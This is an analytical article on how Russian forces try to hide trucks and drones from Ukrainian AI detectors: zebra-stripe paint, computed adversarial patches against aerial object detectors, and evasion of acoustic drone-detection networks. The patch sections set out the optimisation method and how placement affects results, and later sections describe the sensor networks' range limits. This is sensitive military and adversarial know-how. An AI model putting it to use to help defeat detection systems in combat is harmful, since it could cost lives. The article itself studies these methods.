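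Cheap attack drones make decoys less cost-effective. A dummy bomber that draws a cruise missile costing over a million dollars pays for itself many times over. A dummy truck that draws a $6,000 Hornet has to cost less than $6,000 to come out ahead on the price of the weapon alone, although it is worth more if the Hornet would otherwise have hit a real truck. Dummies also can't easily drive down a highway. The War Zone pointed out that software could check whether a vehicle is moving to make sure it is active, which would rule out most inflatable trucks. Paint avoids this limitation because it moves with the truck, and it is also cheap.

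### Whether the stripes work

No published figures appear to compare strikes on striped trucks with strikes on plain ones. Ukraine could best produce them, since its drones' video would show which trucks the software flagged and which it did not, but it has an obvious reason to keep them secret. Truck losses alone would be a poor substitute. Restrictions on cargo traffic along the main road to Crimea began on 21 May, about a week before the first photographs of stripes, so losses there could have fallen because fewer trucks were on the road.

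Several Russian bloggers doubted from the start that the paint would work. One channel, Military Informant, thought it unlikely to affect current algorithms but said it would have to be tested in practice. Another, Two Majors, wrote that the stripes would help only if the truck were driving in a herd of zebras. According to Charter 97, Two Majors had tried the picture on three commercial AI systems, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, and reported that they recognised both the truck and the attempt at camouflage. This shows that the paint leaves plenty of a truck's identifying features visible. But those systems run in data centres and were given a clear photograph, whereas a drone has to search moving video with whatever model fits on its small computer.

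Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), of the Dutch research institute TNO, report the closest measured test in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on 303 web photographs of seven of those types under branches, nets or multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to hide vehicles from infrared sensors as well as the eye. They measured its performance by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many vehicles the detector finds, how accurately it locates and identifies them, and how few false alarms it raises.

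The score dropped from 86.6 on plain vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Nets lowered it by about 26 points and branches by about 32, but multi-spectral camouflage lowered it by only about 11. Stein and colleagues attribute the difference to shape, because branches and nets break up a vehicle's outline, while multi-spectral camouflage mostly changes its surface texture. Stripes also leave the outline intact, so the result suggests they would lower the score less than a net would.

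It's only a rough guide. None of the vehicles had stripes, which create strong false edges that a covering meant to blend in does not. Only four vehicle types appeared under multi-spectral camouflage, so the 11-point gap is between different mixtures of vehicles. The photographs were also mostly ground-level close-ups, in which the vehicles remained easy to see but similar types were hard to tell apart. Mistaking a Leopard tank for an Abrams would not stop a drone from hitting it.

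From farther away, the camera may not resolve the stripes. At 500 metres, each pixel of the 90-degree camera in the first section's example covers 78 centimetres of the truck. Stripes 30 centimetres wide would blur into an even grey, and the model would receive an image of a grey truck instead of a green one. With the 30-degree lens, each pixel covers 21 centimetres, so the stripes would begin to show. The paint could therefore have quite different effects on two drones that run the same model with different lenses.

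The War Zone called the striped trucks far more conspicuous than ordinary ones and said the paint would be useful only where no Ukrainian was likely to see it, even through a camera. It added that the paint is presumably meant to defeat the automatic search, not the final attack. The Hornet reportedly lets an operator select an object, which AI may have flagged, and then attacks it without further guidance. One person could supervise several drones this way but could not watch all their video closely, so the operator may never look at a truck that the software doesn't flag.

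Whether this works depends on how often operators spot trucks for themselves. Suppose the software flags a passing truck with probability $m$, and the operator independently notices it in the raw video with probability $w$. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

$$1 - (1-m)(1-w)$$

In an invented example, the software flags 70 per cent of green trucks and the operator notices 10 per cent, which gives a 73 per cent chance of discovery. Stripes cut the software's share to 40 per cent but raise the operator's to 30 per cent, and the chance falls to 58 per cent. If the operator watches closely enough to notice 60 per cent of striped trucks, the chance is 76 per cent, slightly worse than with plain green. The paint stops helping once the operator notices 55 per cent. Paint that fools the software moderately well is therefore worth having against one operator with six drones, but probably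 harmful against a pilot who watches a single screen.

Thermal cameras are a more serious problem for the stripes. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, said Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras (*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, Modern Ghana, 2026, reprinted from France 24). If the thermal camera does most of the detecting, Marijan said, the stripes would give "very little protection". Black paint absorbs more sunlight than white, so faint stripes might appear in a thermal image on a sunny afternoon, but the hot engine would still show. Nick Reynolds of RUSI was more cautious and said the paint might itself reduce the heat signature, or crews might combine it with thermal camouflage. Neither possibility can be ruled out until someone examines one of the trucks.

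### How long a pattern lasts

Even if the stripes work at first, Ukraine can add striped trucks to its training data. The War Zone also suggested training a drone to search for the pattern. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like it, so the stripes would identify any vehicle wearing them as hostile by default.

Marijan warned that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern could also flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. On roads with mixed traffic, an operator who trusted such a false alarm could kill people. Russia could also exploit this by painting stripes on wrecks and plywood to draw drones away from its trucks, which it could repaint green.

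Humphreys expects any one paint job to have a "brief shelf life". Developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and Russia could then change the paint. Moore had described the same problem with the tyres. If an army takes six months to adjust its model and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day, the army has spent "inordinate amounts of time on computer vision with very little to gain". Moore proposed letting the soldiers who first notice a change label the new pictures and send them for retraining.

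Training a detector to recognise camouflaged vehicles may not require thousands of real photographs of them. Stein and colleagues used Qwen Image Edit, a freely available image-editing model, to add camouflage to their pictures of plain vehicles. They then trained the detector on a mixture of one-quarter edited and three-quarters original pictures.

| Test photographs | Score after training on plain vehicles only | Score with edited pictures added |
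|---|---|---|
| Plain vehicles | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflaged vehicles | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Branches | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Nets | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral camouflage | 75.4 | 70.9 |

The edited pictures recovered a little under half of the performance lost to camouflage, without worsening results on plain vehicles. They didn't help with multi-spectral camouflage, probably because the editing model had too little training on it to draw it properly. After Stein and colleagues tuned the editing model on 14 pairs of pictures and raised the share of edited images to half, the multi-spectral score reached 79.8, though the overall score on camouflaged vehicles slipped to 64.9.

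Zebra stripes should be an easy case, since any general image model has been trained on many pictures of zebras. Ukrainian developers could probably generate thousands of passable images of striped trucks from a few photographs on Telegram, before their drones had filmed many real ones. They could generate spotted and swirling trucks in the same batch, so switching to a new pattern would not necessarily help Russia. The War Zone thought it unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns, and nobody has published a test with painted trucks.

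Ukraine has said little about its response. A spokesman for Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage, and we are continuously adapting too", but declined to give specifics. RFE/RL suggested that the swirling pattern might already be a successor to the zebra stripes, but the pattern seems to have appeared too early to be a response to retrained software. The War Zone had pictures of both patterns by 1 June, only days after the first striped trucks appeared.

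## Computed patterns that make a detector miss a vehicle

Researchers also compute adversarial patches, which are patterns optimised to make a particular detector miss or misread an object. A patch doesn't have to hide the vehicle's outline or match its surroundings. In some digital tests, a patch on a car's roof leaves a detector almost unable to find the car. Printed patches filmed from the air have had much more mixed results.

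### How a program computes a patch

A detector such as YOLOv3 scores thousands of overlapping boxes in each image for whether they contain an object. One box above the confidence threshold is enough to reveal a vehicle, so the attacker has to bring the highest score below it. The computation resembles training, except that the picture changes while the detector's weights stay fixed. A program pastes a rectangle of random colours onto a photographed car, runs the detector, calculates how each pixel of the rectangle should change to lower the highest score, adjusts the pixels slightly, and repeats the process thousands of times. The program needs white-box access to the detector or to a surrogate to calculate these changes.

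Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, added two penalties to keep the pattern printable. In general form, the program looks for the patch $P$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_i \, s_i(v,P)\Big] + \delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(P) + \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

Here $v$ is one view of a vehicle, $s_i$ is the detector's score for box $i$ in that view, and $\mathbb{E}_v$ is the average over many views. The views come from different photographs, with random changes to the patch's size, rotation, brightness and contrast. Without the average, the program would produce a patch that works on one photograph but fails on others.

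The non-printability score (NPS) adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. Total variation (TV) adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckled patterns, whose detail printing and distance would blur. The weights $\delta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each penalty counts relative to the attack objective.

Smoothing a computed pattern can make it more effective even before it is printed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports digital tests of strips around a car. Strips computed with no smoothness penalty cut the detector's scores by 33 per cent, while those computed with a moderate penalty cut them by about 80 per cent. The heaviest penalty made the strips an almost uniform colour, but they still cut the scores by 47 per cent, more than half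 of the best result.

### On the roof or around the car

Woo and Lee compared three placements for a computed patch: a sheet on the car's roof, three strips around the car in a Π shape, and two strips along its sides. They targeted YOLOv3, retrained on overhead pictures of cars. They pasted the patches into photographs of a street taken from about 40 metres up and, as a control, tested random patterns in the same positions. Without a patch, the detector's mean average precision was 56.2.

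| Placement | Cut in score, computed patch | Cut in score, random pattern | Precision, computed patch | Precision, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.6% | 29.1% | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Three strips around the car | 85.5% | 20.7% | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Two strips at the sides | 67.4% | 15.7% | 10.9 | 39.7 |

The paper's headline figure is the 85.51 per cent cut in the detector's score from the three strips. Woo and Lee conclude that strips work best in software and the roof patch works best outdoors. But the roof patch was already slightly more effective in software when measured by mean average precision, which also takes account of how many cars the detector finds. Adding simulated rain, snow and fog to the training views made the cut in score smaller, and Woo and Lee conclude that this doesn't help an attacker. However, it lowered mean average precision further in all six comparisons,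 so it is still unclear whether it helps.

For the outdoor results, the paper divides the detector's mean score for a car over all frames with a patch by its mean score over all frames without one. A lower ratio means a stronger attack. A ratio of 0.25, for example, means the patch reduced the mean score by three-quarters.

Woo and Lee took their outdoor figures from a 2021 paper by Du and colleagues, whom they credit in the caption of their results table. All eleven ratios and both frame totals match, so the two papers report one outdoor experiment. Du and colleagues printed the patches on coated paper and filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony and a drone at 60 metres. The roof sheet was 119 by 84 centimetres, and each strip was 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide.

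On the street, the roof patch gave ratios from 0.20 to 0.34, and the strips gave 0.43 and 0.75. The roof patch did less well in a car park, with ratios of 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 on three cars. Woo and Lee's abstract gives only the street range for the roof patch.

Woo and Lee attribute the difference to alignment. Strips work by changing the car's surroundings, and in software their position and size are exactly right. Outdoors, a small placement error, a change of angle or an obstruction changes how they line up with the car. A roof patch stays fixed to the car. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two measurements of strips. The roof patch would be more useful to an army anyway, because strips on the ground protect only a parked vehicle.

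A patch makes the detector miss a car only if it lowers the car's score below the detection threshold. In the example photographs, unpatched cars scored above 0.9 and the threshold was 0.5. A ratio of 0.34 would reduce a score of 0.9 to about 0.31, so the detector would miss the car, while a ratio of 0.75 would reduce it only to 0.68, so the detector would still report it. The detector's owner could recover some of the misses by lowering the threshold, but this would usually cause more false alarms.

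Du and colleagues also did not test a printed random pattern outdoors for comparison. In their digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut scores in the car park by 51 per cent. The computed patch cut the white car's score by only 25 per cent in the real car park, so a printed random pattern might have done as well or better. The street results are more convincing, because the computed roof patch cut scores by 66 to 80 per cent outdoors, while a random pattern cut them by only 29 per cent in the digital tests.

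### How much of a patch reaches the camera

A patch can only work if the camera records its pattern. A patch $s$ metres wide spans $s/g$ pixels when each pixel covers $g$ metres of ground. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, built this limit into the computation of a 2-metre-wide decal meant for a vehicle's roof. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, the decal spans about 36 pixels. The design was 256 points wide, so each pixel blends a block about seven points across into one colour. The detector therefore receives only about 1,300 pixels from a design of 65,536 points.

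Each pixel of the simulated camera covered 5.6 centimetres from a height of about 40 metres. The two drone cameras from the earlier examples, at 500 metres, would record the same decal in much less detail.

| View | Ground covered by one pixel | Pixels across a 2-metre decal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated camera at about 40 metres | 5.6 cm | 36 |
| Drone camera at 500 metres, 30-degree lens | 21 cm | 10 |
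| Sharp satellite image | 30 cm | 7 |
| Drone camera at 500 metres, 90-degree lens | 78 cm | 3 |

In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues found that the decal's effect dropped quickly with camera height. They tested it with white-box access to SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. When the camera looked almost straight down, the model lost 69 per cent of the vehicles from 19 to 30 metres, 18 per cent from 30 to 40 metres, and 4 per cent from above 50 metres. Across all heights, it lost 29 per cent of vehicles when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical and none beyond 60 degrees. These rates come from only three simulated vehicles, so the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

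A roof decal meant to hide a truck from a detector may not protect it from an attack drone. From far away, the camera blurs the decal and the detector finds the truck. The pattern becomes clear only as the drone gets close, and by then onboard target lock may already be following the truck. A drone diving at a shallow angle would also view the roof from the angles at which the decal did nothing in simulation.

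Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, had probably run into the same problem a few years earlier. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues fixed patches 1.2 metres square to a Jeep in the Californian desert, laid others along its route, and filmed it from a drone, mostly at about 120 metres. In digital tests, their larger patches had reduced one detector's mean average precision from 45 to 0 and another's from 71 to 2. In the desert footage, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

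They ruled out some explanations. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches still triggered false detections, as intended, so the printing had not ruined them. Patches pasted into the desert pictures by software also worked. But shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its size in software removed all its effect, and the trial involved a far greater change of size. One patch would have been 48 metres wide at the scale of the satellite images used to compute it, and the printed version was one-fortieth of that width.

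The trial is therefore strong evidence that patches are sensitive to size, but weak evidence about patches designed for their printed size. Hartnett and colleagues optimised only one of their patches over a range of sizes, and this didn't noticeably help. They also say they trained their detectors with limited resources. They designed their patches mainly to produce false detections that would draw the detector away from the Jeep, whereas Du's were designed to lower the car's own score.

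*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same trial but reports a slightly stronger effect. Up to about 30 metres, the patches made the detectors report the Jeep as two objects instead of one. The two accounts may be compatible, since the detectors still found the Jeep when they reported it twice.

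### Printed colours and plain decals

A patch may also fail because a printer can't reproduce its colours. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that the printed colours were on average 46 per cent less vivid than the ones they had requested. They then computed two kinds of patch with identical settings, one from an idealised palette and one from the measured colours, three times each.

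The measured colours had mixed effects on the attack. They strengthened it against three of six ordinary segmentation models, but weakened it against two of four detectors and against a model that finds whatever a text prompt describes. Three random palettes with similar brightness and vividness had success rates from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent, so the particular hues seem to matter a lot, though nobody has explained why. However, in a test with a smaller decal, all the realism limits together cut the success rate from 4.2 to 0.1 per cent. Those limits covered fine detail, smoothness, colours and resemblance to an ordinary printed design.

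The study had thirteen conditions, made up of ten models plus the text-prompted one with three different prompts. One prompt produced no result because the model could not find the vehicles even without a decal. In each condition, Shrestha and colleagues also tested an ordinary printed design the same size as the decal. The table gives some of the results for the measured colours.

| Model | Type | Vehicles lost, computed decal | Vehicles lost, ordinary decal |
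|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | Segmentation | 76.8% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| RetinaNet | Detector | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | Detector | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| FCOS | Detector | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | 4.1% | 3.7% |

The computed pattern clearly mattered against some segmentation models, but against the detectors it never made a difference of more than 2.6 percentage points with either palette. Without the control, the 5.3 per cent for FCOS would look like a small success for the attack, although almost all of it came from putting something on the roof. Other papers that report a detector's misses without an equal-size control could contain the same error.

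The physical trial was small. Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without the decals, from distances that matched the simulated heights in scale. Of 24 pairs of pictures, 21 fell within the simulated range, and the detector found the vehicle in all 21 pictures with a decal. Zero successes in 21 attempts gives an upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, of

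$$1 - 0.05^{1/21} = 0.133$$

The true success rate could therefore be as high as 13.3 per cent. The simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the trial detected no transfer to the physical world but cannot rule out that the decals worked as well as predicted. The 13.3 per cent limit is probably too low, because it treats the 21 pairs as independent when they came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts once, the limit rises to about 35 per cent. The only success was in one of the three excluded pairs, taken from closer than the simulated range.

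### Camouflage meant to fool people as well

A bright patch is easy for a human to notice, so researchers in several 2026 papers tried to make computed patterns look like ordinary camouflage. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed a clothing pattern with an extra penalty for straying from common military colours. In digital tests, the detector Faster R-CNN missed the wearer 93 per cent of the time, and seven other detectors not used to compute the pattern missed the wearer 40 to 96 per cent of the time. They then printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed a person in them from a drone. They report that the pattern still worked as the wearer's pose and distance changed.

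They also claim the clothing makes wearers harder for humans to detect, but they describe no test with human observers. Their evidence is a measure of colour similarity to the surroundings, which rose from 64 to 75 per cent with the extra penalty. Their simulated camera was only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so the digital results don't cover a drone's view from overhead.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, fixes the colours in advance and lets the program move only the points that determine the shapes. The results look like the angular "splinter" camouflage that some armies already use. In tests on computer-generated people, a detector's average precision was 0.59 to 0.70 with random splinter patterns and 0.26 to 0.29 with optimised ones. The effect carried over to other versions of the YOLO detector.

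The shapes lost most of their effect in colours other than those used to compute them. Sun, mud and washing change the colour of cloth, so a pattern that depends on exact colours may not last long in the field. The Fraunhofer paper includes no physical test and does not claim physical stealth. It also cites research by Van der Burg and colleagues, who found that standard detectors could stand in for human observers in camouflage tests, except at close range. If so, camouflage that fools people at a distance should already fool many detectors, even if its pattern was not computed.

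Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) computed patterns to cover a vehicle's whole body. They report in *R-PGA* that their pattern reduced detectors' average precision further than the best rival patterns, by 6.56 per cent in digital tests and 6.12 per cent in physical ones. They targeted the detectors in self-driving cars, which view other vehicles from much closer than a drone searching a road does. Both figures are comparisons with other computed patterns, so they don't show how much better the pattern is than plain green paint.

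### Why digital success shrinks

The biggest reason is probably that digital tests let a patch fit the test conditions too closely. Shrestha and colleagues tested patches on 24 simulated pictures of vehicles from above. When they computed a separate patch for each picture, the segmentation model missed all 24 vehicles. A single patch for all vehicles and views, with no limit on colours, hid 14, and one that also met the printing limits hid 10. So even in simulation, requiring one patch to work everywhere reduced the number of hidden vehicles by 10, while the printing limits reduced it by only 4 more.

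Not knowing the enemy's model may matter less than these physical limits. Zhang and colleagues digitally attacked a simple model that sorted tiny pictures into ten categories. With full access to the model, they cut its accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent. Without its design or training data, they still cut accuracy to 18 per cent. But their attack could change every pixel. A patch on a truck changes much less of the image, so it is less able to compensate when the attacker's stand-in model is a poor match for the enemy's.

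When patterns fail, Lou and colleagues blame the simulations and the practice of averaging results across viewing angles. Simulators simplify light and materials, so a program can exploit effects that no paint can reproduce. In an earlier version of their own method, the pattern could look different from each direction, which a painted surface can't do. A good average can still include a few angles from which the pattern always fails, so they search for the worst views and optimise the pattern for those.

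Even rare failures can expose a vehicle on video. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a patch working in 99 per cent of frames would still let a detector identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, assuming failures are spread evenly over 30 frames a second. Real failures would more likely cluster at certain angles, so a truck might stay hidden for a minute and then appear for several seconds, which is long enough for a drone to lock on.

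Three groups report success in physical tests: Du and colleagues with roof patches, Yan and colleagues with clothing, and Lou and colleagues with vehicle camouflage. Their conditions were easier, so their results don't really contradict the failures. Du and colleagues had full access to the detector, computed their patches from photographs of the same street and car park, and filmed from no more than 60 metres. The clothing and the camouflage covered most of the target. Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee as independent support for a gap between digital and physical results, but the outdoor figures in Woo and Lee's paper come from Du and colleagues. The figures for the street show the roof patch working about as well outdoors as in software.

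A computed pattern could therefore plausibly hide a vehicle from a drone a few tens of metres away if the attacker has captured the drone's model. At several hundred metres, there is little reason to expect a roof-sized patch to work. Even at close range, the pattern would have to work better than a cheap camouflage net to be worth using, and a net also hides the vehicle from people. Du, Hartnett, Shrestha and their colleagues did not include a net in any of their outdoor vehicle trials. The defender can also train the detector on pictures of patches, which reduces the advantage of computing one.

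### Satellite images

Researchers designed patches to fool detectors in overhead images before anyone tested a printed patch from a drone. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes an early patch by den Hollander and colleagues, meant to replace a large camouflage net while covering only part of the target. They tested it only in software. Du and colleagues presented their results as a threat to satellite image analysis, but their cameras were 40 and 60 metres above the cars. In a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, the sheet they put on a car's roof would be four pixels long.

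To span 36 pixels in such an image, a patch would have to be nearly 11 metres wide, larger than most trucks. Zhang and colleagues think that patches against distant sensors might need to be the size of football fields, and that they could be used only on fixed or rarely moved targets. A hangar or a parked bomber might be such a target. Satellites pass at predictable times and photograph the ground at a nearly constant scale, so an attacker would have fewer views to plan for than with a drone. Nobody in these studies photographed a printed patch from orbit, so it is unclear whether that advantage would be enough to make a patch work.

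Other attacks on satellite analysis change the image file after the satellite has taken the picture, which avoids the limits of printing and distance. The attacker needs access to the computers that hold the images, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder with such access could do more damage in other ways. Hartnett and colleagues suggest a more realistic case, in which one organisation collects the images and the attacker alters them on their way to another organisation for analysis. If the first organisation signs each file cryptographically, the second can detect the change before its model processes the image.

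## Listening for drones, and attempts to escape the microphones

Paint and patches don't hide a drone from a microphone. Ukraine relies heavily on microphones to find Shaheds, the propeller-driven attack drones that Russia sends in mass raids. Radar often misses them because they fly low, where hills and the curve of the Earth hide them, but their piston engines are loud. A microphone also emits no signal that Russian forces could trace, as a radar does. To escape, Russia has to change the drones' sound or fly them so that defenders can't act on what they hear.

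### From a microphone to a gun crew

Each passing propeller blade makes a pulse of sound. If a propeller has $N$ blades and turns $\Omega$ times a minute, the pulses arrive at a frequency of

$$f_0 = \frac{N\,\Omega}{60}$$

A two-bladed propeller turning 6,000 times a minute would hum at 200 hertz, with further tones at 400, 600 and so on. The engine adds its own tones.

A computer cuts the recording into short slices and measures the energy at each frequency in each one. The result is a spectrogram, a picture with time running across and frequency running up, in which a drone appears as a stack of nearly parallel lines. The detector is usually an image-recognition network trained on labelled spectrograms. Drones are rare in the recordings, as they are in camera footage. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Hear and destroy* (2023), a founder of the Ukrainian acoustic project Zvook estimated that wind,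 traffic, chainsaws, cows and other harmless sounds made up 99.9 per cent of its recordings.

Zvook places each microphone at the focus of a dish half a metre wide, usually on a mobile-phone tower. The Economist's *How Ukraine's new tech foils Russian aerial attacks* (2024), which Charter 97 reposted, gives Zvook's range as about 5 kilometres for drones and 7 for cruise missiles. An alert typically reaches the army's Delta software in under 12 seconds, with a nine-second recording so that a person can check the alert.

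One microphone can show that a Shahed is near, but not where it is or where it is going. A server calculates its position and course from the times at which different sensors detect it. If two sensors 10 kilometres apart along its path detect the same kind of engine 195 seconds apart, the drone is flying at about 185 kilometres an hour, which is normal for a Shahed. Newer sensors have several microphones and can also estimate the direction the sound is coming from. In 2024, Zvook was aiming for an accuracy of about 5 degrees, which would still leave an error of more than 400 metres at a distance of 5 kilometres.

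The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Acoustic Lily Pads* (2024), a study based partly on interviews with developers, describes how a larger network called Sky Fortress works. Each sensor classifies the sound on the device and sends a short report within 30 seconds. The server combines the reports, uses a second neural network to remove false alarms, and calculates a track. Crews with machine guns on pickup trucks receive the track on tablets, and their commanders decide whether to fire. The US Army's lessons-learned centre found a similar design across Ukraine's acoustic networks, according to Breaking Defense's *US soldiers learn to identify drones by sound* (2026).

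General James Hecker, then commander of US air forces in Europe, said that in one raid Ukraine's acoustic network detected about 84 drones and Ukraine shot down all but four (*The War Zone's Ukraine’s Acoustic Drone Detection Network Eyed By U.S*). That result is impressive, but Hecker admires the system and chose the example, and the 84 would not include any drones the network missed.

### Zvook and Sky Fortress are two systems

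*Mobility Matters* (Davis, 2024), an article in a US Army air defence journal, states that Zvook was renamed Sky Fortress. This is wrong, or at least was no longer true by the end of 2022. AlgorithmWatch's *From cloning actors’ voices to detecting missiles* (2022) counted 40 Zvook installations that December, when Sky Fortress already had more than 8,000 sensors, according to its developers.

The hardware and the organisations differ too. Petrov (2023), reporting for the defence publisher Janes, described Skyfortress as a non-governmental organisation whose sensors were Android phones in flat boxes, connected to an air force system called Virazh. The sensor Davis describes has both the phone in a flat box and Zvook's dish, so the article probably merges two designs. UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress* traces the story back to Zvook, so the two may share an origin, but it also says that Zvook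 operates independently of Sky Fortress.

| Date | Network | Sensors | Reported cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Zvook | 40 | Not given |
| December 2022 | Sky Fortress | Over 8,000 | Not given |
| July 2024 | Zvook | About 270 | About $500 |
| July 2024 | Sky Fortress | About 9,500 | $300 to $500 |
| Mid-2025 | Sky Fortress | 14,000 | $400 to $1,000 |

In mid-2025 NATO was funding another 15,000 Sky Fortress sensors, partly to replace the oldest ones. At that time Zvook covered 5 per cent of Ukraine. By September 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Zvook covers Ukraine’s skies for under €50 million*, Zvook's sensors covered the country at 1,000 metres and below. Zvook may have grown very quickly, or the newer claim may include other networks' sensors.

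### The 3 per cent episode

Davis gives the best-known account of a complete cycle of countermeasure and response. Russia modified its drones and missiles to change their sound, and the system's accuracy fell by 3 per cent. After the sensors picked up the new sound a few times, the developers retrained the model and accuracy returned to its earlier level.

Sky Fortress's developers gave different figures, probably for the same episode, to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's researchers. They said detection of Shaheds fell from 99.6 to 95.5 per cent until they updated the software. This means the network went from missing 4 drones in every 1,000 to missing 45.

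The effect on each microphone could have been much larger. If a drone passes $n$ sensors and each detects it independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If five sensors along the route detect drones independently, the network detects 99.6 per cent of drones when each sensor detects 67 per cent, and 95.5 per cent when each detects 46 per cent. A change that removed almost a third of each sensor's detections could therefore appear at the server as a loss of only four points. Real sensors are not fully independent, since wind can stop several from hearing a drone at once, but the example shows why a dense network can still work well after a change that would badly impair a single sensor.

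The general story is believable, because a quieter exhaust still leaves the propeller's hum, and a different propeller shifts the lines in the spectrogram without removing them. The Economist also reported in July 2024 that Russian units were muffling or altering their drones' sound and that the detection software adapted quickly. But its named expert on Sky Fortress was the founder of the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, so the report is not clearly independent confirmation. UNITED24 Media repeats the 3 per cent figure without adding a new measurement.

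The figures deserve much less trust. Davis doesn't define accuracy, date the episode or describe the modification, and lists only published articles as sources. The 99.6 per cent comes from the people who built the network, and it can't be the share of all Russian drones that the network detected. By the alliance's figures, Sky Fortress had tracked a little over 2,200 Shaheds, while Ukraine had counted 4,630 drones launched by February 2024. The rate may cover only drones that flew low over working sensors. It is also unclear how the developers counted misses, or how long the lower rate lasted.

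Davis's claim of a zero false-positive rate (no false alarms) is worse. It describes Zvook, whereas the fall in detection describes Sky Fortress. In the Ukrainska Pravda interview, Marian Sulym of Zvook said that false positives "no longer happen", after the team had spent a month teaching the model to ignore mooing cows. AlgorithmWatch, which drew on the interview and which Davis cites, instead reported that Zvook had eliminated false *negatives* (missed targets). In 2024 Sulym told The Economist that the false-positive rate was about 1.6 per cent.

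Even that number is hard to interpret. Sulym probably meant that 1.6 per cent of alerts were wrong. If instead 1.6 per cent of harmless nine-second clips set off an alarm, each station would raise about six false alarms an hour and the 270 stations together would raise more than 1,700, too many for anyone to use the network.

### Flying higher and faster

Retraining can teach a model a new sound, but it can't make a distant drone louder. Sound pressure falls by 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, and air absorbs the higher tones fastest. If a sensor has a range $R$ and the drone flies at height $h$, the sensor covers a circle on the ground of radius

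$$\sqrt{R^2-h^2}$$

The makers of FENEK, another Ukrainian acoustic system, claim a range of up to 3 kilometres against Shaheds, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian FENEK Acoustic Systems Now Capable of Detecting Cruise Missiles*. A sensor with that range would cover a 44 per cent smaller area against a drone flying at an altitude of 2 kilometres than against one near the ground, and it would not detect a drone above 3 kilometres. More sensors could fill the gaps at 2 kilometres but not above 3. Hecker put the practical ceiling for acoustic detection at about 3 kilometres.

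Sky Fortress's developers said that Russia raised the Shaheds' altitude, but this exposed the drones to more sophisticated Western air defences. Radar works better against a target clear of the ground. Flying higher still helps Russia with costs, because it takes the drones out of range of gun crews. One of the crews' larger weapons, the ZU-23 twin cannon, has an effective range of 2.5 kilometres. It could not reach a Shahed at 3 kilometres even if every microphone below detected the drone, and Ukraine would have to use a missile, an aircraft or an interceptor drone.

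Jet engines pose a different problem. Air defences recorded about 180 jet-powered drones in all of 2025. Russia launched roughly 1,500 in July 2026 and more than 2,500 in August, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*. These drones can fly at 500 to 700 kilometres an hour.

A jet drone has the advantage of arriving soon after its sound. It is not necessarily harder to recognise. Zvook has trained its models on jet sounds since its early work on cruise missiles, and the claimed ranges of both Zvook and FENEK are longer for cruise missiles than for Shaheds. The table compares a jet drone with a Shahed, each flying straight at a single sensor, using Zvook's claimed ranges and reporting time and assuming that a jet drone is as loud as a cruise missile.

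| | Propeller Shahed | Jet drone |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 185 km/h | 600 km/h |
| Range at which the sensor can detect it | 5 km | 7 km |
| Time to fly that distance | 97 s | 42 s |
| Time for the sound to reach the sensor | 15 s | 20 s |
| Time for the alert to reach the army | 12 s | 12 s |
| Warning left | About 70 s | About 10 s |

Sensors closer to the border give more warning. A propeller drone detected 50 kilometres away takes about 16 minutes to arrive and a jet drone about 5, and any delays shorten the warning. But gun crews often have to drive to the drone's path, and in 5 minutes at 60 kilometres an hour they cover only 5 kilometres. Faster software could save some of the 12 seconds, but nothing can shorten the 20 seconds the sound takes to reach the microphones.

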